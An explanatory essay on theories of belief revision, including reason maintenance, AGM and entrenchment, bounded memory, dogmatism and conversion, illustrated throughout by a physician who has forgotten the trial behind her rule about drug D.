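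At the start, there is no reason for *Fabricated*, so it is out, and *Sound* and *Harmful* are therefore in. When the journal makes its announcement, someone adds an unconditional reason for *Fabricated*, which brings it in. The only reason for *Sound* no longer applies, so *Sound* goes out. *Harmful* then loses its only reason and goes out too. The announcement never mentioned drug D, but it changed the belief through the stored reasons.

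The system keeps reasons even when they don't apply. If the journal admits that it accused the wrong trial, deleting the reason for *Fabricated* brings *Sound* and *Harmful* back in. With a fourth node for the teacher's report and a reason leading from it to *Harmful*, the rule would have stayed in throughout. Keeping it would be correct, but a node can only be in or out, so the system can't show that her credence should fall from 94% to 67%.

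Doyle also requires every belief to have a non-circular argument behind it. Suppose the physician believes that D is harmful because the whole ward avoids it, and that the ward must have a good reason for avoiding it because D is harmful. These two beliefs can't support each other unless at least one of them also has an outside reason. On a coherence theory, their mutual support could count in their favour.

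Reason maintenance handles undercutting evidence easily but needs extra steps to handle rebutting evidence. The stored reasons don't mark "D harms older patients" and "D is safe for older patients" as contradictory, so someone has to enter that fact. A separate procedure then traces the arguments behind the contradiction and gives up an assumption they depend on. If the arguments depend on no "unless" assumptions, the system keeps both beliefs. The forgetful physician has the opposite problem, since she can easily respond to a contrary trial but can't trace a retraction to her rule.

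Doyle also shows how to make the system behave as Harman recommends. To build in epistemic conservatism, the system gives each belief a further reason when it first goes in, which applies unless someone has directly challenged the belief. *Harmful* then stays in after the announcement, because news that the trial was fabricated doesn't directly challenge the claim that D is harmful.

### The AGM theory

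The main rival to reason maintenance is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, with no record of where they came from. The set also contains everything that follows logically from those sentences. Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, one can read the set as what the person is committed to believing.

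The theory covers three kinds of change. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision keeps the whole set consistent by first removing whatever contradicts a new belief and then adding it. In *The dynamics of belief systems*, Gärdenfors (1992) gives a faulty measuring instrument as a case for contraction, because someone who discovers the fault must give up beliefs that rested on its readings.

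There are usually several ways to remove a belief. If someone believes both that the trial was sound and that a sound trial would prove D harmful, she can stop believing that D is harmful by giving up either one. The theory doesn't say which. It lays down postulates, or conditions, that any reasonable contraction should meet. The six basic ones are:

- What remains is again a complete set, containing everything that follows from it.
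- Removing a belief adds no new ones.
- Removing a belief that the person doesn't hold changes nothing.
- The belief really is gone afterwards, unless it is a truth of logic.
- Logically equivalent beliefs get the same treatment.
- If the person later adds the belief back, she regains everything she lost by removing it.

Two further postulates govern the removal of a belief of the form "A and B". One is that a belief should survive the removal of "A and B" if it would survive the removal of A and would also survive the removal of B.

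The last of the six, called Recovery, expresses the idea that people should lose as little as possible. It is also the most disputed, and one standard objection involves undercutting evidence. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. Recovery then requires him to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although he has no evidence for either except the novel. This happens because, to give up as little as possible, he stopped believing that she had a child but kept the belief that *if* she had one, she had both a son and a daughter. That belief also came from the novel, but his set of beliefs doesn't include a record of where each one came from.

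To choose what to give up, Gärdenfors proposed an ordering of beliefs by epistemic entrenchment. When something has to go, the less entrenched belief goes first. The ordering has five postulates of its own:

- If B is at least as entrenched as A, and C as B, then C is at least as entrenched as A.
- If A implies B, then B is at least as entrenched as A, because nobody can consistently give up B while keeping A.
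- "A and B" is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts.
- Claims that the person doesn't believe come at the bottom.
- Only truths of logic can come at the very top.

Within these limits, a belief's place in the ordering depends on how useful it is for inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature should generally outrank single facts because they explain more. Likewise, a principle that settles many cases is likely to outrank a report of one trial. So the ordering tends to protect principles for their usefulness, whatever the evidence for them was.

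AGM also implies that the forgetful physician does nothing wrong. Under AGM, a person who learns something consistent with everything she believes should add it and give up nothing. A physician who remembers the trial believes it was sound, so she has to give something up when she learns it was fabricated. A physician who has forgotten the trial has no beliefs about it that the news could contradict, so she adds the fact that somebody fabricated a trial and keeps her rule.

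In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies argue that no theory of this kind can work, because it represents only what people believe and the logical relations between those beliefs. People base their beliefs on arguments, most of which could be defeated, and a theory needs to represent those arguments to determine which of them new information defeats. Pollock and Gillies conclude that virtually all of AGM's postulates are false. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) reaches a related conclusion by proving that four claims commonly associated with coherence theories are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set. The paper attributes the incompatibility to ignoring the distinction between beliefs that people derived from other beliefs and those that they did not.

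### Can an ordering replace the reasons?

Gärdenfors thought that an entrenchment ordering could do most of what stored reasons do. Doyle describes his example, in which someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. She then stops believing that it is raining. Should she still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat?

In the logic that AGM uses, "A or B" follows from A alone. So while she believes that it is raining, she also believes "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat", which rules out a dry day with the hat on, and "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat", which rules out a dry day with the hat off. Together these claims imply that it is raining, so to stop believing in the rain, she must give up at least one of them. If Oscar wears his hat only because of the rain, the first claim is more entrenched, so she keeps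 it and gives up her belief that he is wearing his hat. If he wears his hat whatever the weather, the second claim is more entrenched, and she still believes that he is wearing it.

The ordering therefore contains information about which beliefs depend on which. Gärdenfors considered a general definition, based on Wolfgang Spohn's work, in which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first would mean giving up the second. He recognised that this definition allows circular reasons, and hoped someone would find a better one.

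Doyle points out a worse problem: the definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. The physician had a trial and a teacher's report. If she stops believing either one, the other still supports her rule, so by this definition neither is a reason for the rule. Doyle sees little prospect of repairing the definition by comparing only the entrenchment of the two beliefs and their logical combinations.

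Even a better definition would leave the physician with the same difficulty. The ordering can show that her rule depends on the trial only if it includes claims about the trial. Once she has forgotten the trial, she can't rank those claims, so the ordering can't show the dependence either.

### What does it cost to store reasons?

Gärdenfors argued that keeping track of the sources of beliefs is "intellectually extremely costly" and that the effort far outweighs the benefits. People seldom learn that the justification for a belief has failed, so most beliefs would remain justified even if nobody checked. He also cited psychological evidence that people rarely remember their reasons for a belief.

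Doyle replies that Gärdenfors doesn't estimate the computing resources needed to store reasons, or compare them with what his own method needs. If none of the reasons has an "unless" condition, the time needed to update a reason maintenance system grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs mentioned in the reasons. With "unless" conditions, such as the one about fabrication in the three-node example, the worst case is exponential, so each additional belief can multiply the time. But revising beliefs with an entrenchment ordering can also take exponential time, even if the ordering never changes.

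But an ordering that is supposed to show what depends on what has to change whenever the person finds a new reason for something. AGM contains no rules for changing the ordering, so Doyle can't directly calculate how much computation this takes. He argues instead that if an ordering contained all the information in a set of reasons, anyone could revise beliefs by translating the reasons into an ordering and then using it. This would itself be a method of revising from reasons, so the translation and revision together couldn't take less computation than the most efficient such method. An ordering rich enough to recover the reasons therefore takes about as much computation to update as the reasons do. An ordering could take much less only if it left out some of the information, or if the translation itself took a lot of computation.

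An ordering is also hard to supply. Doyle (1990), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objects that Gärdenfors's theory requires a complete ranking of every claim, when the guidance available in most real subjects is only partial and ambiguous. The usual considerations can conflict. The physician's rule has stood for ten years, which might count in its favour, but a new trial has the advantage of being recent. She can more easily record that a rule came from a certain trial than decide where it ranks among everything else she believes.

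Doyle answers the claim that an ordering would do the same job with fewer resources, but not Gärdenfors's other point, that people seldom need to know the grounds for their beliefs. Suppose that one in 200 of the physician's rules rests on evidence that is later withdrawn. She would have to record the grounds for all 200 to correct that one. This would hardly be worthwhile for opinions about restaurants, but it might be for rules about which patients get a drug.

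The psychological evidence does not show that storing reasons is a bad idea. Doyle notes that designers of computer systems want a useful method, and that people may prefer a machine that reasons differently from them if it helps them do better. He also distinguishes recording reasons from requiring every belief to have one. In 1990, he and Michael Wellman designed a system that stores reasons but uses them to revise beliefs only when that seems convenient. Its beliefs can therefore outlast their support for a time, much as people's do, but the record of what supported them remains available.

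## When is it right to resist new evidence?

A physician who has forgotten the trial behind a belief won't realize that the trial's retraction bears on it. People also resist evidence that they know bears on their beliefs, and sometimes they are right to. Locke thought so, and advised against yielding to every clever arguer. People may have a great deal of past experience supporting their belief, or very little memory to work with. They may be following a custom that works for reasons they don't know, or have reason to distrust the source of the new evidence. Each of these justifies resistance only up to a point, and that point is harder to identify for someone who has forgotten her grounds for the belief.

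### One more case against a hundred

Suppose the physician wants to know how often drug D causes dangerous bleeding in older patients. She scores each patient 1 for a bleed and 0 for none, and after each new patient she adjusts her average:

new average = old average + (1/n) × (latest score − old average)

Here *n* is the number of patients so far, including the latest. The hundredth patient moves the average by only 1% of the difference between that patient's score and the old average. This is the formula for a cached value, except that the learning rate shrinks with each patient. If the true rate of bleeding never changes, she should average this way, because it gives every patient equal weight.

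A long record is a good reason to change an estimate slowly. If 2 of 10 patients have bled and the next one does too, the average rises from 20% to 27%. If 20 of 100 have bled, one more bleed raises it only to about 21%. A physician who remembers just "about one in five" can't tell whether the next bleed should raise her estimate to 27% or 21%. She can update her rule about D from the odds alone, but only if the facts about D haven't changed since she arrived at those odds.

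Such facts do change. A manufacturer may alter the tablets, or doctors may start prescribing smaller doses, and old cases then become a poorer guide to the next patient. A simple way to let old evidence fade is to keep the learning rate constant, as with a cached value. At a rate of 0.05, an old observation keeps 95% of its influence after one step, half after about 13.5 steps, and less than 1% after 100. But the average never settles. Even if the rate of bleeding stays the same and she sees thousands of patients, her estimate will be no more precise than a plain average over 39 patients.

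The best learning rate depends on how quickly the world changes. As *Inducing Affective Learning Biases with Cognitive Training and Prefrontal tDCS* explains, a single surprising outcome is probably noise in a stable setting, but in a volatile one it may mean that the underlying probabilities have shifted. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the experimental evidence on how well people adjust to this as equivocal. Participants in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020) changed their learning rates with the volatility of the task. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (2025), adolescents and adults learned more slowly in the volatile setting, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

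Letting old evidence fade can be useful even when nothing changes. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) describes an unchanging problem on which a program that keeps adjusting to recent data does better than any that settles on a fixed answer. The same thing happened in computer Go, where a program too simple to represent the whole game can play better by adapting to the current position.

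Someone who defends an old belief by citing her experience needs to know roughly how much experience she had and how old it is. A doctor who has forgotten both, for example, may count ten patients as a hundred or rely on patients who took a different tablet.

### Five states of memory

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied how well someone can choose between two hypotheses if she can't store the evidence. Her entire memory is one of a fixed number of values, which she can update after each observation. Wilson (2003; revised version published 2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, used a similar model to explain why people seem stubborn.

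Suppose D is either harmful or safe, with even odds at the start. Reports arrive one at a time, and each is correct two times out of three, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The physician must decide at some unknown moment, probably after many reports. With unlimited memory, she could count them and become almost certain. But she has only five memory states, from 1 (confident that D is safe) to 5 (confident that it is harmful), and she knows only which state she is in.

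She could move up one state after each report of harm and down one after each report of safety, staying put if she is already at the end. In the long run she would be right about 84% of the time, since misleading reports would keep moving her away from the correct end. She could instead stop listening once she reaches state 1 or 5. Starting from the middle, she would then be right 80% of the time, because her decision would rest on a lead of only two reports.

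The best rule falls between these. In states 2, 3 and 4 she moves after every report. In states 1 and 5 she ignores nearly all contrary reports, but very occasionally, at random, lets one move her back towards the middle. The ends are four steps apart and each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, so she is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely to cross from the wrong end to the correct one as the other way. She therefore spends about 16 times as long at the correct end, which makes her right about 94% of the time. In general, if each report has a likelihood ratio of *r* and there are *N* states, her long-run odds of being right are *r* to the power of *N* − 1. If she never left an end after reaching it, the exponent would be half as large.

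A person following the best rule would seem closed-minded to someone who watched her briefly. Wilson gives an example of two people with four memory states each, one starting in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both receive one report of safety and then two of harm. The first person drops to state 1 after the report of safety and probably stays there. The second drops to state 2, then climbs to 3 and 4 after the reports of harm. Both are now more convinced of the view they leaned towards at the start. When reports differ in strength, a person following the best rule ignores all but the strongest kind on each side.

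This is a good argument for being hard to move, but not for being immovable, since never leaving the end states cuts her accuracy from 94% to 80%. It also assumes that the truth about D never changes and that many more reports are coming. Wilson notes that the rule can perform poorly in the short run, a serious drawback for a physician who will see only three trials of D in her career. She can also keep written notes instead of relying on memory alone. With nine states instead of five, her odds of being right would be 256 to 1, so a physician who takes notes has much less reason to ignore reports.

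### Customs that nobody can explain

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can say what the fence is for. Somebody took the trouble to build it, presumably for a reason, and the first reformer's failure to think of one is weak evidence that there wasn't any.

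The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a root that many people in the tropics live on, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but small amounts of cyanide left in the food can do damage that builds up over years. A cook who skipped the other steps would save a lot of work and see nothing wrong with her family for a long time. Portuguese traders took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the methods for processing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of Africa.

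The cook's own experience is a poor test of the custom, because the harm from dropping it comes late and is hard to trace. She is right to resist evidence that seems good, such as a month of healthy meals made the quick way. She also couldn't tell Chesterton's reformer what the extra steps are for. Her case therefore supports sometimes keeping a custom even when nobody alive can explain it, which is a stronger principle than Chesterton's.

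People have defended harmful customs in the same way. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years on the authority of ancient medicine. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis tallied the outcomes of pneumonia patients and found that bleeding did far less good than his colleagues believed. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries. Both customs were widely accepted, and the people who followed them could give reasons for doing so.

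The age of a custom counts more in its favour the faster bad customs die out compared with good ones. If 80% of useful customs last for centuries and 40% of harmful ones do, lasting that long favours a custom being useful by a likelihood ratio of 2, no better than the word of the physician's teacher. The ratio should be higher when the people who choose the custom suffer from its faults, and when they can see and copy neighbours who do better. It should be lower when the harm falls on people with no say, such as girls whose families bound their feet. It should also be low for a treatment like bleeding, because many patients recover whatever the doctor does and he can take the credit.

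A ward that has avoided drug D for twenty years has hardly tested its custom, because no patient there has taken the drug. Once chemists can measure the cyanide in a meal, a cook can try a quicker method without waiting years to learn whether it is safe.

### Distrusting the source of a correction

In the continued influence effect, people keep using retracted information, perhaps because they don't believe the retraction. Suppose a reliable witness raises someone's odds on a claim from even to 8 to 1. A less reliable source then says the witness was wrong, and this denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The odds should fall to 4 to 1, so the person should still think the claim is probably true. If the second source is as reliable as the first, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/8 and the odds should return to even.

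*Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) reports experiments with 151 and 146 participants that tested whether people behave like this. Everyone except a control group read an invented news report in which one source gave some information and another retracted it. The experiments varied each source's credibility separately. When the original source was more credible, the retracted information still influenced participants strongly, by more than 0.82 standard deviations compared with people who had read neither the information nor the retraction. When the retracting source was more credible, the information had no lasting influence. Both results are what we would expect from reasonable people.

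In the second experiment, however, the information still had an effect of more than 0.51 standard deviations even when the two sources were equally credible. Weighing the sources can't explain that, and Hey and colleagues conclude that the effect is partly reasonable and partly a failure of memory.

A person has to remember both sources to weigh one against the other. If a salesman for D tells the physician that her old trial was fabricated, she can reasonably trust the trial over him, but she can't if the journal that published it says so. If she has forgotten the trial, she can't make this comparison, because she knows only who is speaking now.

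The person who teaches a belief may also teach distrust of those who dispute it. The physician's teacher might have told her that D is harmful and that the manufacturer would deny it. When the manufacturer does deny it, the teacher's prediction has come true, and he may seem more trustworthy than before. The philosopher Endre Begby calls such warnings evidential preemption. They can be fair, since manufacturers do have an interest in denying harm. But if the teacher's warning is the physician's only reason for distrusting the manufacturer, she still has only his word both that D is harmful and that the denial should be distrusted.

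### The dogmatism paradox

A person might go further and distrust all contrary evidence just because it is contrary. The philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to permit this. He presented it in a talk in 1972, and Harman first published it the following year. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out the steps, which for the physician run as follows:

1. She knows that D harms older patients.
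2. If D harms them, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. So she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. She wants above all not to lose a true belief or gain a false one.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence her.

Each step of the argument looks harmless, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all evidence against it. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, points out the absurd consequence that a dogmatist's beliefs would depend on the order in which she heard the evidence. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree about D. The dogmatist believes the one she consults first and dismisses the other as misleading, so she would have reached the opposite belief if she had consulted them in reverse order.

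Harman's solution is that people can lose knowledge by learning something new. Before the physician sees any contrary evidence, she may know that such evidence would be misleading. But after she reads a good study showing that older patients do well on D, she may no longer have enough evidence to know that D harms them. If so, she no longer knows that the study is misleading, so she has no right to dismiss it.

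Kripke answered that his argument concerns a resolution made in advance. Why shouldn't the physician cancel her journal subscriptions while she still knows that D is harmful?

One reply is that, at odds of 16 to 1, she still has about a 6% chance of being wrong. Suppose a study would report harm 97% of the time if D is harmful and safety 96% of the time if D is safe. A report of safety would have a likelihood ratio of 1/32, enough to make her abandon the rule. If she reads the study, she has a 2.8% chance of giving up a true belief and a 5.6% chance of giving up a false one. Her chance of being right rises from 94% to 97%, so she should read it.

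In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) replies to the dogmatist without relying on probabilities. Someone lifts a suitcase, judges that it weighs about 15 kilograms, and believes that it weighs less than 18. She could check whether it weighs more than 17.5. The dogmatist warns her that a "yes" might make her give up a true belief. But checking will change her belief only if the suitcase does weigh more than 17.5 kilograms, and supposing it does, she isn't sure that it weighs less than 18. So she has no reason to think that checking would harm her. In other cases, Salow argues, people who really believe something should also believe that they won't meet strong evidence against it, so they have nothing to avoid.

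*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead accepts that ignoring contrary evidence does no harm if a belief is true and the only aim is to keep true beliefs. In the same way, an airport guard can skip the check for a passenger he knows is harmless. This is correct but gives little guidance, because a person with a false belief may feel just as sure that she knows. The paper grants that ignoring contrary evidence is a poor general policy, since many of our beliefs are false.

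Salow assumes in his argument that people will respond rationally to what they learn and won't lose evidence they already have. When they can't count on this, avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic. A physician who expects to remember a sales brochure's claims but forget who wrote it may do well not to read it. Peirce recalled a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend gave one fair reason, that Peirce was no expert in economics and might fall for bad arguments. He then added that Peirce already admitted free trade to be the true doctrine and wouldn't want to believe something false. Kripke made this second argument almost a century later.

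### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Both groups became more confident in their original views. They had examined the unwelcome studies more closely than the welcome ones, and the faults they found were mostly real.

Kelly argues that scrutinizing a study more closely because we doubt its conclusion is different from dogmatism. A dogmatist rejects the study because he believes its conclusion is false. Someone who scrutinizes selectively looks for a fault because she doubts the conclusion, but if she finds one, she rejects the study because of the fault. The fault is as good a reason for rejecting the study as it would be for someone who had hoped it was right.

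People also search harder for alternative explanations when evidence goes against their beliefs. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a believer in deterrence takes this as confirmation and looks no further. A sceptic looks for some other difference between the states. If she finds a plausible one, the figures give her less reason to believe in deterrence than they give the believer, because she knows of a rival explanation and the believer doesn't. Scientists also spend more effort on results their theories can't explain than on those they can, and Kelly doubts that this is unreasonable.

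The trouble comes when many such steps add up. Suppose the physician reads four studies of D. Taken at face value, two have a likelihood ratio of 2 and two have a ratio of 1/2, so they cancel out. She checks the two unwelcome ones carefully and finds a fatal flaw in one. That leaves a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2, so her odds in favor of the rule rise from 16 to 1 to 32 to 1. A colleague who starts at 16 to 1 against the rule checks the other two studies, finds a fatal flaw in one of those, and ends at 32 to 1 against. Neither has made a mistake about any study. If both had checked all four and found both flaws, the two remaining studies would have cancelled out and neither doctor's odds would have changed.

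Kelly thinks that someone unaware of this tendency can be reasonable in her final opinion, because it fits all the evidence she has. He compares her to a person who hears about a man called Leopold only from a friend, and doesn't know that the friend passes on only the bad news. Once she learns about the tendency, she should become less confident in any belief that has probably benefited from it.

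Standard probability theory supports this advice. Someone who reads evidence fairly can't expect it to make her more confident on average, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must balance. The single study described earlier would probably raise the physician's credence from 94% to nearly 100%, but it has about an 8% chance of lowering it to 33%, so the average is still 94%. If she can predict that an evening's reading will make her more confident in her rule, she should suspect that she isn't reading fairly. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to reject the standard assumptions to do so. A reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, defends them.

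Kelly is particularly suspicious of opinions that people pick up early and keep while their reasons for them change. Such a person may admit that her first reasons were weak but say that this no longer matters, since she has better ones now. Kelly answers that the person may have those better reasons only because she already held the belief. The physician, too, may have found new support for her rule since she forgot the trial. If she had spent those ten years believing that D was safe, she would probably have found faults in some of that support and might have found good reasons to prescribe the drug.

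## Why is it harder to change many principles together?

Since forgetting the trial, the physician may have come to support her rule partly with her other beliefs. Suppose she believes that drug D harms older patients, that the teacher who warned her about it was a good judge of drugs, and that D's manufacturer publishes misleading trials. Each belief makes the other two more plausible, so she can't easily give up one while keeping the others. Conversion, which need not be religious, means replacing many connected principles together.

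### Three beliefs that support one another

The difficulty appears even in a very small model that scores 1 point for each pair of the physician's beliefs that agree. If new evidence favours the opposite of all three beliefs, so that D is safe, the teacher was a poor judge and the manufacturer is honest, each belief she changes to fit the evidence adds half a point.

| Beliefs changed | Agreeing pairs | Gain from evidence | Score |
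|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

If she accepts only that D is safe, she has to suppose that a good judge got it wrong and a dishonest company happened to be right. That could be true, but it is less likely than what she first believed, so her score halves. The completely new set of beliefs is the best, but she will never reach it if she revises one belief at a time and accepts only improvements.

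Larger sets of beliefs are harder to change. If *n* beliefs all support one another, changing *k* of them breaks *k* × (*n* − *k*) agreements and gains *k*/2 points from the evidence. Ten such beliefs score 45 at first, 22.5 when she has changed five, 40.5 when she has changed nine, and 50 when she has changed all ten, so the score stays below its starting value until she changes the last one. But every change from the sixth onwards raises the score, so someone who gets past the middle should finish quickly. This may be why some conversions look sudden after years of hesitation.

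The loss in the middle arises partly because belief in the model is all or nothing. If each extra point instead made a set of beliefs twice as probable, the old set would have a probability of about 16%, the new one 44%, and the six mixed sets would share the remaining 40%. A physician who could keep all eight sets in mind would be about 65% confident in each of the new beliefs, and she could get there gradually. The difficulty comes from considering one change at a time while holding everything else fixed.

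Before the new evidence arrived, the old set and its complete opposite would both have scored 3, so agreement among her beliefs gave her no reason to prefer either set. But if she has forgotten her original evidence, that agreement may be the only support she can see.

### Quine's web and Kuhn's revolutions

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that we test beliefs against experience together, not one by one. He compared them to a fabric, and later a web, that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the web, some belief has to change, but the observation doesn't determine which one. A person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, and for the same reason no belief is completely safe from revision. Quine thought people prefer to disturb the whole as little as possible. Because many other beliefs depend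 on those near the centre, this preference protects them, as the entrenchment ordering in AGM does.

Nineteenth-century astronomers protected Newton's theory of gravity in this way. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they supposed an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Looking for a planet was a sensible first step both times, since nobody could tell from the discrepancy alone whether Newton's theory was at fault.

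In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn described how the centre itself changes. Scientists mostly do what he called normal science, which is solving puzzles within a paradigm (a shared body of theory, methods, standards and model solutions). They tolerate results that don't fit, but if enough serious ones accumulate, the field enters a crisis and some scientists adopt a new paradigm. Kuhn compared this switch to a conversion, and to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit. He thought the switch had to happen all at once or not at all, because supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. In the three-belief model, they would also disagree about the scores.

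Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, complained that this made scientific revolutions a matter of mob psychology. Kuhn answered that scientists on both sides value accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. They can weigh these differently and so reasonably disagree for a while, but they are still responding to reasons. Donald Davidson objected to the stronger suggestion that people with different paradigms can't fully translate each other's claims. He pointed out that Kuhn had explained the old theories very well in modern English, which he could hardly have done if the suggestion were true.

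Larry Laudan's objection matters most for conversion. In *Science and Values* (1984), he argued that scientists change their theories, methods and aims at different times, and that whatever they keep gives them reasons for changing the rest. The result looks like a leap only if one compares the beginning with the end. The move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy fits his view well. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre in 1543 but kept circular motions. Later in the century, Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Many astronomers found this attractive because it kept much of what was good in Copernicus without contradicting the physics of the day. Kepler introduced elliptical orbits in 1609, and Newton explained them in 1687.

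So a halfway position is not always worse than both ends. Kuhn's account works best when the halfway position is worse, and historians have to establish whether it is in each case.

### Do established scientists change their minds?

A newcomer with no old beliefs to give up can adopt the better set. The physicist Max Planck concluded that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Kuhn quoted him but thought most scientists can be persuaded in the end.

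Studies have found little sign that older scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than younger ones. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues reported that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, cite this and similar results, and suggest that scientists may lose too much by ignoring a true revolution. They studied ordinary research instead, where a leading scientist might have more power to hold back change.

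Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 scientists, out of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They defined each scientist's subfield as the papers on the same topics as that scientist's recent work. Software found these papers by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts, ignoring who had cited or worked with whom. The researchers then matched these subfields with similar ones whose elite scientists were still alive, and compared how the number of papers changed in each after the death.

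Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the rise had made up for the fall. Among the papers by everyone else, the number that would rank among the most cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they drew more on ideas from outside it.

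The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Outsiders also seemed to hesitate to enter tightly knit subfields. After the deaths of the most-cited stars, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 22% in subfields whose papers were relatively unlike one another and by about 7% in subfields whose papers were more alike. This is consistent with a tightly connected body of ideas being harder to enter, but the difference could be due to chance.

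These results give Planck's remark only limited support. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, which shows who was publishing but not whether anyone had changed their mind. The collaborators may have written less because they had lost a colleague. The newcomers' work mostly added to earlier ideas rather than overturning them.

### What a change of mind costs the believer

A believer may also have a career or friendships that depend on the old beliefs. In a chapter on error, Locke imagines a professor of forty years' standing whose authority a newcomer threatens to overturn. The professor would have to confess that what he taught thirty years ago was a mistake, and that he had sold his students "hard words and ignorance at a very dear rate". Locke doubts that any argument could persuade such a man to "disrobe himself at once of all his old opinions". He thinks arguments would only make the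 professor hold on tighter, as the wind did with the traveller's cloak in the fable.

The professor at least accepts the facts and argues only about how to explain them. Locke thought that people who learned their principles in childhood are harder to persuade, because they use those principles to decide what is probable and will sometimes deny the evidence of their own senses. They don't remember acquiring the principles, which are as old as their earliest memories, so they treat them as sacred. Forgetting makes a principle stronger here, because people who remembered a nurse or a parent teaching it to them might ask how that person knew. Locke saw no hope of persuading them until they agreed to examine the principles themselves.

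In *Beliefs Are Like Possessions* (1986), the psychologist Robert Abelson gives a more general account of such attachments. He points out that people speak of acquiring, holding, inheriting and abandoning beliefs, and he thinks they also treat many beliefs as they treat their furniture. They show their beliefs to people who will appreciate them, resent criticism, and avoid replacing a major one because it "would upset the whole collection". A belief can be valuable to its owner because friends share it, because it is unusual, because it expresses who she is, or because it supports her other beliefs. None of these reasons depends much on whether the belief is true.

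Abelson meant this mainly for beliefs that people can't easily test, such as opinions about distant governments. The physician can't easily test her rule either, since she never gives D to older patients.

In a survey that Abelson cites, most strong supporters of capital punishment said their fundamental reason was that it deters crime. Over 90% of those who gave this reason said they would still support it if completely clear evidence showed that it did not deter crime. This suggests that their support didn't really rest on deterrence. They might have had other good reasons, such as a belief in retribution, so this answer alone doesn't show that they were unreasonable. Abelson acknowledged that much of his theory was speculation when he published it. For example, he had no evidence for his suggestion that people become more attached to a belief merely by thinking they have held it for a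 long time.

*Why and When Beliefs Change*, a more recent psychology paper, describes belief change as an economic transaction in which people compare how useful the old and new beliefs are. The benefits can be internal, such as feeling good, or external, such as money, and only some depend on the belief being accurate. People change their minds when the benefits change or when they start paying attention to different ones.

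The three-belief model can include these personal losses. Changing all three beliefs raises the physician's score by 1.5. If embarrassment or lost friendships also lower her score by 0.6 for each belief she gives up, the whole change leaves her 0.3 worse off. Showing her the entire new set at once would help with the drop in score partway through the change, but not with these personal losses. She would also need a way to change her mind with less embarrassment or fewer lost friendships.

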